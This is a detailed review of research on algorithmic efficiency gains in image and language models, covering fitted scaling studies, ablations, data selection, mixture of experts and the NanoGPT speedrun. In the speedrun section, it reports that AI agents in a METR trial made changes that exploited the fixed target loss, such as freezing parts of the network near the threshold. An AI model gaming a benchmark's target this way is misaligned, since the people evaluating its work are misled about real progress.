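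Each study converts its results into compute savings, so the different performance measures matter less. But the studies define compute differently. Erdil and Besiroglu count every pass through the training images, while Ho and colleagues multiply parameters by the size of the dataset, so training on the same text 100 times counts the same as training on it once. The last row of the table also depends partly on definitions. In the language formula, a method that learns as much from fewer tokens saves both data and compute, because each token takes compute to process. In the image formula, a method that needs fewer passes through the same images saves only compute.

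The language rate also includes gains from better training text, which the fit can't distinguish from gains from better algorithms. Most of the image classifiers were trained on the same images, so better data contributed less to their rate. If the overall rates are equal, the algorithms themselves may have improved faster in image classification.

The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent. Both studies assume that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate and that better algorithms can substitute for compute. These assumptions don't force the two rates to be equal, but a mistake in a shared assumption could push both estimates in the same direction. Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a changing one. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed once, trying the start of each year from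 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced change only for 2017.

The fits give some support to rate transfer, since they are consistent with equal rates. A forecaster in 2022 who assumed language models were improving as fast as image classifiers would have come very close to the estimate published two years later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the two results to log rates of 0.92 and 0.99 a year and pools them with other estimates into one baseline for efficiency progress. Pooling makes sense only if there is a common rate to estimate, and the intervals on these two results are too wide to establish that there is one.

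The fits provide almost no evidence about whether techniques transfer between image and language models, because the formulas use only the date to represent better methods. The image study includes classifiers based on the Transformer but does not estimate how much compute that design saved, so there is no image figure to compare with the 9.6-fold gain in language.

### Noisy benchmarks

Perplexity scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, and including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of fixed size cut another model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. In the language fit, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so either change had a larger effect than three years of progress.

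Ho and colleagues reply that average testing practice can't have changed enough from year to year to explain a steady 10% improvement. They also refitted the formula to account for vocabulary size and got 5.5 months. When they kept only the models trained on a benchmark's own training text, about 85% of the total, they got 5.7 months. Both results are close to 6.1 months, so these two problems probably don't affect the rate much.

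The estimate depends more on how repeated passes through the same text are counted. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model had processed, the halving time fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed one pass for models whose papers gave no number, it fell to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. They are sceptical of both estimates because a model learns less from later passes. When they adjusted for this, the halving time was 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated models with no reported number of passes.

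A more direct check suggests slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of two older ones with less compute, and found halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. They don't rely on these figures, which come from few models and depend on the chosen target. Both figures lie within the published interval of 2 to 22 months because that interval is so wide.

ImageNet has the opposite problem, since everyone used it. One of the image study's authors calls it "just a bad benchmark" in the LessWrong discussion, and says they chose it because older models had no scores on better ones. Researchers could try ideas directly on ImageNet and keep whatever raised the score, including tricks that help little with other images. The fit counts such tricks as algorithmic progress. The same author expects progress towards much more general AI to be slower for this reason,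 and advises against forecasting it from a point estimate of about one doubling a year.

### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Both formulas treat all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their methods are.

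If labs with unusually good methods also train on unusually large datasets, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to data. The estimate of β will then be too high, and the estimated rate of progress, ν/β, will be too low. But labs with better methods might instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without it. In that case β will be too low and the estimated rate too high. Whitfill proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the error in the estimated rate always has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and the quality of methods within a year, but the sign of that correlation is hard to know.

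Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that progress is overstated. In experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed, β is about 0.37, but the preprint's fit gives 0.04. If the fitted ν is correct but the fitted β is nine times too small, progress in the use of data is nine times slower than the fit implies. Effective data would then grow by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the halving time would be about seven years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons.

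Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which their data can hardly distinguish the high exponents found in some experiments from the low ones found in others. The missing floor E may also contribute. If a large part of the loss can't be removed, fitting a formula without a floor will underestimate both β and ν by roughly the same proportion, so the ratio ν/β will barely change. Ho and colleagues doubt that the floor matters, because the exponents stayed similar when they added one. But the fitted floor was close to zero on the main benchmark, so that test provides little evidence about the effect of a larger floor.

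Whitfill also simulated the problem using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the language study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates are off by a factor of two to three, much less than a factor of nine, but the size of the error depends on how much the quality of methods varies between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

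In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because other approaches give similar answers. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37, and unlike the perplexity fit, it includes improvements made after pretraining. But these comparisons also use released models, whose developers chose the budgets, so they don't fully avoid the problem that Whitfill describes.

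The image fit has the same weakness, but the bias may differ in size or even sign between image and language models. Most image researchers used the same fixed dataset and chose only how much compute to use, while language developers chose both their data and their compute. The true rates could therefore differ even if the measured rates are similar.

### The same gain at every scale

In the invented example, two years of better methods had the same effect as using 7.4 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP. The formula gives the same factor at 10^15 or 10^25, because it represents better methods only as multipliers on effective parameters and data. The gain from some real improvements depends on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Ho and colleagues calculate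 that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. Their preprint gave factors of 1.75 and 4, and Epoch AI's summary of it estimated that the change was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, which now looks too high.

Ho and colleagues tested whether gains depend on scale by fitting variants of their formula in which the exponents change over time or differ between Transformers and other designs. In the preprint, a variant in which only the exponents improve predicts the models left out of the fit about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. But variants that combine changing exponents with the usual yearly gains do nearly as well as the preferred formula, so the data don't rule out gains that depend on scale.

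This matters most for the 22,000-fold figure. Older designs such as LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales, and few researchers try to optimize new methods for small amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that their results are not good evidence that a very small model using every modern method could match a very large one. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the problem is serious, because two changes that help more as compute grows account for 88% of the extrapolated gains on a log scale. If so, part of the measured yearly rate reflects how quickly developers increased compute, and the rate would fall if they stopped increasing it.

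## Experiments that remove or replace parts of language models

In an ablation, researchers put one old part back into a current model and measure how much extra compute it then needs, to find out which methods produced the gains in language models. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran a series of ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. At the small scale of these experiments, all the methods they tested together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

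### Putting old parts back

The ablations train a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. For each change, Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This is an easy target, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 200 and a good modern model gets far below that.

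| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as optimizer | 1.67 |

Normalization rescales the signals inside a network so that they don't become too large or too small. Batch normalization, which greatly helped image classifiers, calculates the scale from a whole batch of examples. Layer normalization calculates it from a single input, which is more reliable for text, and RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization by not subtracting the average. Where a model normalizes matters more than which formula it uses. The original Transformer rescaled its main signal after adding each layer's output to it. Newer models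 rescale only the input to each layer and leave the main signal alone, which makes training more stable.

Position encoding gives the model each token's place in the text. A Transformer's attention compares tokens but ignores their order, so without position encoding it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The original method adds a pattern of sine waves to each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position, so the result depends on how far apart two tokens are. The gain from rotary encoding probably depends on the length of the text, and these models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

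A network applies a nonlinear activation function between its linear steps, because a stack of purely linear steps could do no more than a single one. GeLU passes each value through a fixed curve. SwiGLU also multiplies it by a second learned signal, which acts as a gate. The gate adds parameters, and the gain of 1.17 already accounts for them.

The optimizer sets how far to move each parameter after each batch of text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all parameters, while Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the step for each parameter based on the size of its recent gradients. The gain of 1.67 depends on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly train a Transformer with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences, but they cite other work in which SGD performed almost as well as Adam with the right settings.

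Newer optimizers may help less as models grow. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, reports that the fastest ones, including Muon, beat a well-tuned AdamW by a factor of 1.4 in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. The pattern isn't universal. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient lost their advantage in larger models, but AdEMAMix and MARS were far ahead of the rest at 720 million parameters. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, takes the growing use of Muon as a sign that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

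### Do the gains multiply?

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule all at once. The separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. With the switch from an LSTM included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Testing one old part at a time in this way would overrate every new part.

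The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. With those figures, the gain from the LSTM to the retro Transformer is about 2.2, and the separate gains multiply to 7.8, which is not very far above the measured total of 5.9.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hardly any shortfall. They trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the baseline's final loss. With about 50 million parameters, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84, rotary encoding 1.87 and FlashAttention 1.06. These multiply to 3.65, and the three together gave 3.48. (FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory. It saves almost no operations but cut training time by between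 a fifth and a third.)

They call these three methods compute-independent, meaning the gain should be similar at any scale. But in a model with about 110 million parameters, the combined gain was only 1.80. They call two other methods compute-dependent: sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation. In the smaller model, both made training less compute-efficient, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67. In the larger one, the gains rose to 0.96 and 0.93. Yet both variants of the larger model ended with a lower loss than its baseline, which by Sanderson and colleagues' own definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The runs were also about a twelfth as long as a full GPT-2 training run. Short runs at two model sizes are weak evidence for sorting methods into those that depend on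 scale and those that don't.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from published results. In these estimates, the compute-dependent methods look much more valuable, with gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, compared with about 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalization. Many of these estimates are rough. For example, the rotary encoding estimate comes from two models, with 110 million and 65 million parameters, that did about equally well on a set of language tests. The comparison did not control for other differences between the models.

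### Mixture of experts and data selection

A dense model uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing more operations per token. Routing is hard to get right in very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models. Instead, they used a twofold efficiency gain from earlier studies and assumed it was the same at every scale.

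That assumption now looks doubtful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the gain grows with compute. To check their formula, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any token, on a trillion tokens. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, using about a seventh of the compute. For designs like this one, their fitted coefficients imply a gain of a little under 3 at 10^18 FLOP and about 7 at 10^22. Forethought cites another study in which the gain reaches 20 by 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the effect is unsettled, even if its direction is clear. These figures don't include the memory needed to hold all the experts.

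Data selection changes which text a model is trained on. A filter might drop repetitive documents, or keep only those that a classifier rates highly, so that less compute goes into useless text. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data selection. They estimated from the literature that it improved compute efficiency by at most a factor of 3, and left it out of their total.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different text aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better models improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark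 score nearly add up. However, changing both together improved compute efficiency by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Gains from data can also shrink with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. With little compute, the raw sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version once they had trained long enough. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, so a large training run had to repeat that text many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering a 240-trillion-token collection may stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest runs so far.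 *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that learn from pictures with captions. Keeping only the best 10 to 20% of examples worked best in short training runs, but lost its advantage in longer ones as the examples repeated.

### A gain that grows with compute

An LSTM stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size summary, while a Transformer can access any earlier token directly. A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, but this saves time rather than operations, so it doesn't count as a saving in FLOP.

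Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 20.5 and 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to what was left. Suppose that the remaining loss is A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one. When the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a smaller amount C′, where

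B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a), so C′ = (B/A)^(1/b)·C^(a/b)

The gain is the ratio of the two:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b)·C^(1 − a/b)

If a equals b, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain changes with compute, and it grows if the new method has the steeper curve.

The fitted values are A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needs 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP and the Transformer needs 1.25 × 10^15, a gain of about 7. To reach 2.5, the LSTM needs 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP and the Transformer needs 3.4 × 10^16, a gain of about 25. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29; the differences come from rounding. Since 1 − a/b is 0.28, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The gain of 25 is partly an extrapolation, because by a rough count their biggest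 LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP.

The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat the two as equal and conclude that the small changes since 2017 help about equally at different scales. They found the same for the change from SGD to AdamW.

### Balancing model size and data

The other gain that grew with compute came from Chinchilla scaling, which corrected an earlier rule. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for a bigger model and only a little for more text. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the error in the earlier rule to experiments on small models, a miscount of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at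 the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error from Chinchilla's formula for loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.22. The corrected rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12, and could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules are about equally good near 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP the corrected rule needs about 7 times less compute to reach the same loss, and this gain keeps growing at larger compute budgets.

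This assumes that developers followed the old rule until 2022 and the new one afterwards, but for many models nobody knows what they did. The formula gives a gain of about 18 at 10^24 FLOP, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate only 1.6 for PaLM, which used more compute. Developers may have departed from the old rule before anyone corrected it.

### The projection to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, though the largest runs used far more. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, 3.7-fold from correcting the balance, and 2.6-fold from everything else, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. The combined gain is 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of it, and the Transformer and the correction together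 account for 88%.

The calculated gain depends on whether 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the old method's compute or the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain starting from the old method's compute, and on that reading the published coefficients for the retro Transformer give a gain of only about 230. If the figure is instead the Transformer's compute, the coefficients give about 1,400, close to the 1,309 they report for the Transformer and the correction together, so they seem to have meant the Transformer's compute. The total of 3,360 then implies that an LSTM would need more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a typical model of 2023, far beyond any scale at which they tested one.

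The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. When they made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent but not the coefficient, which also changes the predicted losses at small scales, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The yearly rates vary less. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, a total of 3,360 is about 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 11 months, and the narrower range is 1.75- to 2.6-fold a year. Replacing the LSTM and correcting the balance accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

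Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total. Better data could explain much of the gap. So could mixture of experts, since counting it as a 7-fold gain instead of a 2-fold one would raise the total to nearly 12,000. Better tokenizers, which split text into tokens, probably explain less. Gundlach and colleagues quote a gain of 1.68 for them but leave it out of their total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure is too high and that it comes from using a tokenizer built for English on many other languages.

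Epoch AI objects that the projection runs about five orders of magnitude past the experiments, and that the difference in slope might change over that range. The LSTM is another weak point. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer, which did better than two at the sizes they tried, and removed dropout (a method of preventing overfitting), which lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test. But during training, its learning signal ran back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use 128. They accept that more tuning might improve how the LSTM scales. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers well, and few have tried to do the same with LSTMs.

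A redesigned LSTM called xLSTM does much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with dense Transformers in 672 training runs, and it reached a lower loss for the same compute throughout the range from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and most of their runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. The experiments at MIT deliberately left out later kinds of LSTM, so this result doesn't contradict them. But it means that the factor of 352 is a gain over one old design, and a different line of research might have achieved much of that gain without the Transformer.

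### Progress relative to what?

A single invention can look like a series of inventions if its efficiency gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year by the same method, with a budget that grows 4.1-fold a year. Measured against an LSTM, the developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because larger models gain more from the one-time switch to the Transformer. The developer's efficiency relative to a dense Transformer is always 2, so its growth rate is zero.

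The appropriate baseline depends on the question. Comparing with the LSTM helps estimate how much compute the methods of 2012 would need today. To predict whether next year's methods will beat this year's on the same budget, it is better to compare with current models, since a rate of improvement measured from an LSTM does not guarantee that they will.

This makes it harder to apply the rate of efficiency gains in one kind of model to another. In an invented example, two families of model both replace a method that has an exponent of 0.067 with one that has an exponent of 0.093. The new method works equally well in both, but compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year in one family and 1.5-fold in the other. Measured against the old method, efficiency therefore rises about 1.7-fold a year in the first family and 1.2-fold in the second. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given level of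 performance halves every 15 months in the first family and every 53 months in the second.

Study design also affects the measured rate. Hernandez and Brown kept their target at AlexNet's accuracy, so their 16-month halving time leaves out any gain that appears only with more compute. The language models Ho and colleagues studied used more compute almost every year, so their rate includes such gains. Some of the difference between the two rates may therefore come from how the researchers measured them rather than from differences between images and text.

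Gains in compute efficiency also depend on absolute scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, someone who always trains with 10^16 FLOP would gain only about 20-fold in a decade, with the compute needed halving every 28 months instead of every 11. A forecaster who applied the faster rate to a family of small models could badly overestimate their progress, even if those models used all the same methods. The forecast could also be too low, because data filters and some optimizers help small models more than large ones. To correct for scale, the forecaster would need the scaling exponents for the new family. Researchers have found that Transformers also have a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs in speech recognition, but that comparison covers only one of the methods.

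## Public contests to train a small language model faster

Entrants in public contests start with an old model design and speed up its training one change at a time, whereas in the MIT ablations, researchers put old parts back into a modern model. All entrants use the same data, hardware and target. They publish the code and training time for every record, so anyone can see how much time each change saved when an entrant introduced it.

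### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text (a perplexity of about 27). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a replica of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and his time counts as the first record. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets entrants change almost anything except the stream of text. Because results vary between runs, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower.

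By April 2026 the 82nd record had brought the time down to 81 seconds, a 33-fold speedup. By late October it was 6.7 seconds. These were the largest steps:

| Date | Training time | Reduction | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 min | 30% | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 21% | Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 32% | New activation function, normalization inside attention, some layers starting at zero |
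| November 2024 | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 24% | Shortcuts that carry early signals to later layers |
| November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.0 min | 30% | FlexAttention |
| 2026 | 67.6 → 39.9 s | 41% | Many changes at once, including more 8-bit arithmetic |
| October 2026 | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 83% | Hints from a lookup table |

Together, the five steps from 2024 made training 5 times faster, which is nearly half of the 33-fold speedup on a log scale. The rest came from 76 smaller steps, many of them under 2%.

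Muon is an optimizer that changes a weight matrix by similar amounts in all directions, whereas an ordinary optimizer may change it strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. If the averaged gradient is the matrix G = USVᵀ, where S holds the size of the change in each direction, Muon applies roughly UVᵀ instead. Jordan estimates that the model then learns about 1.5 times as efficiently from its training text, for less than 2% more time. Adopting FlexAttention, a software tool that computes attention between selected tokens only, took less invention and let one entrant train on stretches of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024.

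The October 2026 record uses statistics from text that the network is mostly not trained on. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used the computer's ordinary processors, until then mostly idle, to count which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that are rare even in that collection, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, its loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain, however, comes from everyday phrases. A model with these hints may reach a loss of 3.28 having learned less than GPT-2 had, so this sixfold speedup is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

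### Fewer operations or faster ones

Some changes shorten training time without reducing the number of operations, because the chips perform them faster. In October 2024, a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. That November, a less precise number format cut it from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes.

Even so, most of the early speedup came from training on less text. When the record stood at three minutes, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens, 13.7 times fewer than Karpathy's 10 billion, and the time had fallen 15-fold. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record and found that everything other than savings in operations contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup between 2024 and early 2026. The PyTorch upgrade and the number format alone gave 1.15-fold,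 so other changes presumably made the chips work less efficiently, or the estimates are slightly off.

Engineering accounted for a larger share of the gains in some periods than in others. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough time savings for sixteen changes from 2025. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and pure engineering, such as fetching data in the background, saved about 9.

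Karpathy's code was already fast in 2024, so the contest misses earlier gains from running operations faster. Estimates of those gains differ widely. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports Parker Whitfill's calculation of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since 2019, with the number of operations needed falling 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that reduction comes to between 27- and 41-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for running the operations faster. Gundlach's comparison of training costs in 2019 and 2024 leaves a factor of only a little over 2, but the prices it uses are so uncertain that the true factor could be negligible or fairly large.

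### An uneven pace

The training time halved about every two months from May 2024 to mid-January 2025. It then halved every 12 months until April 2026, and in less than two months, on average, from April to October 2026. Progress was also uneven within these periods. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024, and then the time fell from 31 minutes to 5 in under seven weeks. It barely changed from late January to August 2025.

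The early pace mostly reflects how quickly entrants applied what other researchers already knew. METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by the source of each idea. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Some ideas came from work on images. Jordan had settled many of Muon's details in a contest to train image classifiers, and an entrant adapted a pattern of shortcuts from the U-Net, a network designed for images.

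A two-month halving time is therefore a poor estimate of how fast the field discovers new methods. Gundlach instead treats the contest's speedup as progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, because Karpathy's replica stayed close to the original design. Spread over seven years, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 17 to 18 months. That is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. Both measurements use an old model's performance as the target and keep the training data fixed. The contest even excludes better tokenizers, although one unofficial entry saved time with one.

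The match with image classifiers depends on these restrictions. When Gundlach adds a rough tenfold gain from better data and better use of data, the rate rises to about 2.2-fold a year, a halving time of 10 or 11 months.

### What a 1% speedup costs

In a later study, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records took. Two prolific entrants said that six of their records, which together cut the time by 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours. For all the records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and discussion, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because the model's estimates for those six were too low. Since early 2025, each 1% speedup has taken about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours, or seven months of full-time work for one person.

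The effort needed for each 1% gain stayed roughly stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect good ideas to become harder to find. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the effort. One entrant spent roughly another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, and the estimate leaves out the research behind borrowed methods. By the AI model's estimates, a copied idea took about 2 hours for each 1% gain, and an invented one took about eight times as long. A contest that starts with many published methods left to try will therefore need less effort for each gain at first, whatever kind of model it uses.

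METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.6 seconds in March 2026. In earlier trials that started from a 2024 record, the models had recalled later entrants' solutions. Starting from record 78, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models produced no speedup that held up on retesting. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000, but this excludes their computing costs, while most of the AI models spent 70 to 90% of their money on running experiments.

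METR then asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes. The maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The best changes included a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the training steps. Other changes exploited the target loss of 3.28, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

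Agents gain more when they start from a less refined design. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a separate track, which lets entrants improve only the optimizer and measures training steps instead of seconds. Judging from the published percentages, the starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record was about 2,600. Opus 4.8 cut the count by 8%, to 3,018, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. In earlier runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to build on.

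On the main track, records credited to AI systems have brought only small improvements. *Aster* (2026) reports that its AI system, also called Aster, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6%. By the time this change entered the official list, other entrants had reached 92.1 seconds, and the change saved only 0.5%. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* counted five AI-credited records and found no clear acceleration in the contest, but the jump to 6.7 seconds came two months later.

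### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project aims to match the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as cheaply as possible, with no restriction on data or hardware. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat cost $73 in January 2026 and scored slightly higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

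Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses how this might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| System optimization (running the same operations faster) | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600, so their product isn't evidence for any one of them. Byrnes also wrote the post quickly and disclaims expertise. The hardware factor has some independent support, since Epoch AI's estimate of 30% more computation per dollar each year compounds to 6.3-fold. But Gundlach puts the hardware gain at about 10-fold already by 2024. If so, the other three factors could multiply to no more than 60.

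Only the algorithm and data factors reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold saving, or a halving time of 16 months; learning algorithms alone would give a halving time of 36 months. A rough count of operations gives a smaller saving. A guide to nanochat on Mintlify shows a run that used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, it used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 21 times as much. Gundlach thinks the amount of training GPT-2 received could be three times higher or lower, so the saving could be anywhere from 7- to 63-fold, which includes Byrnes's estimate of 40.

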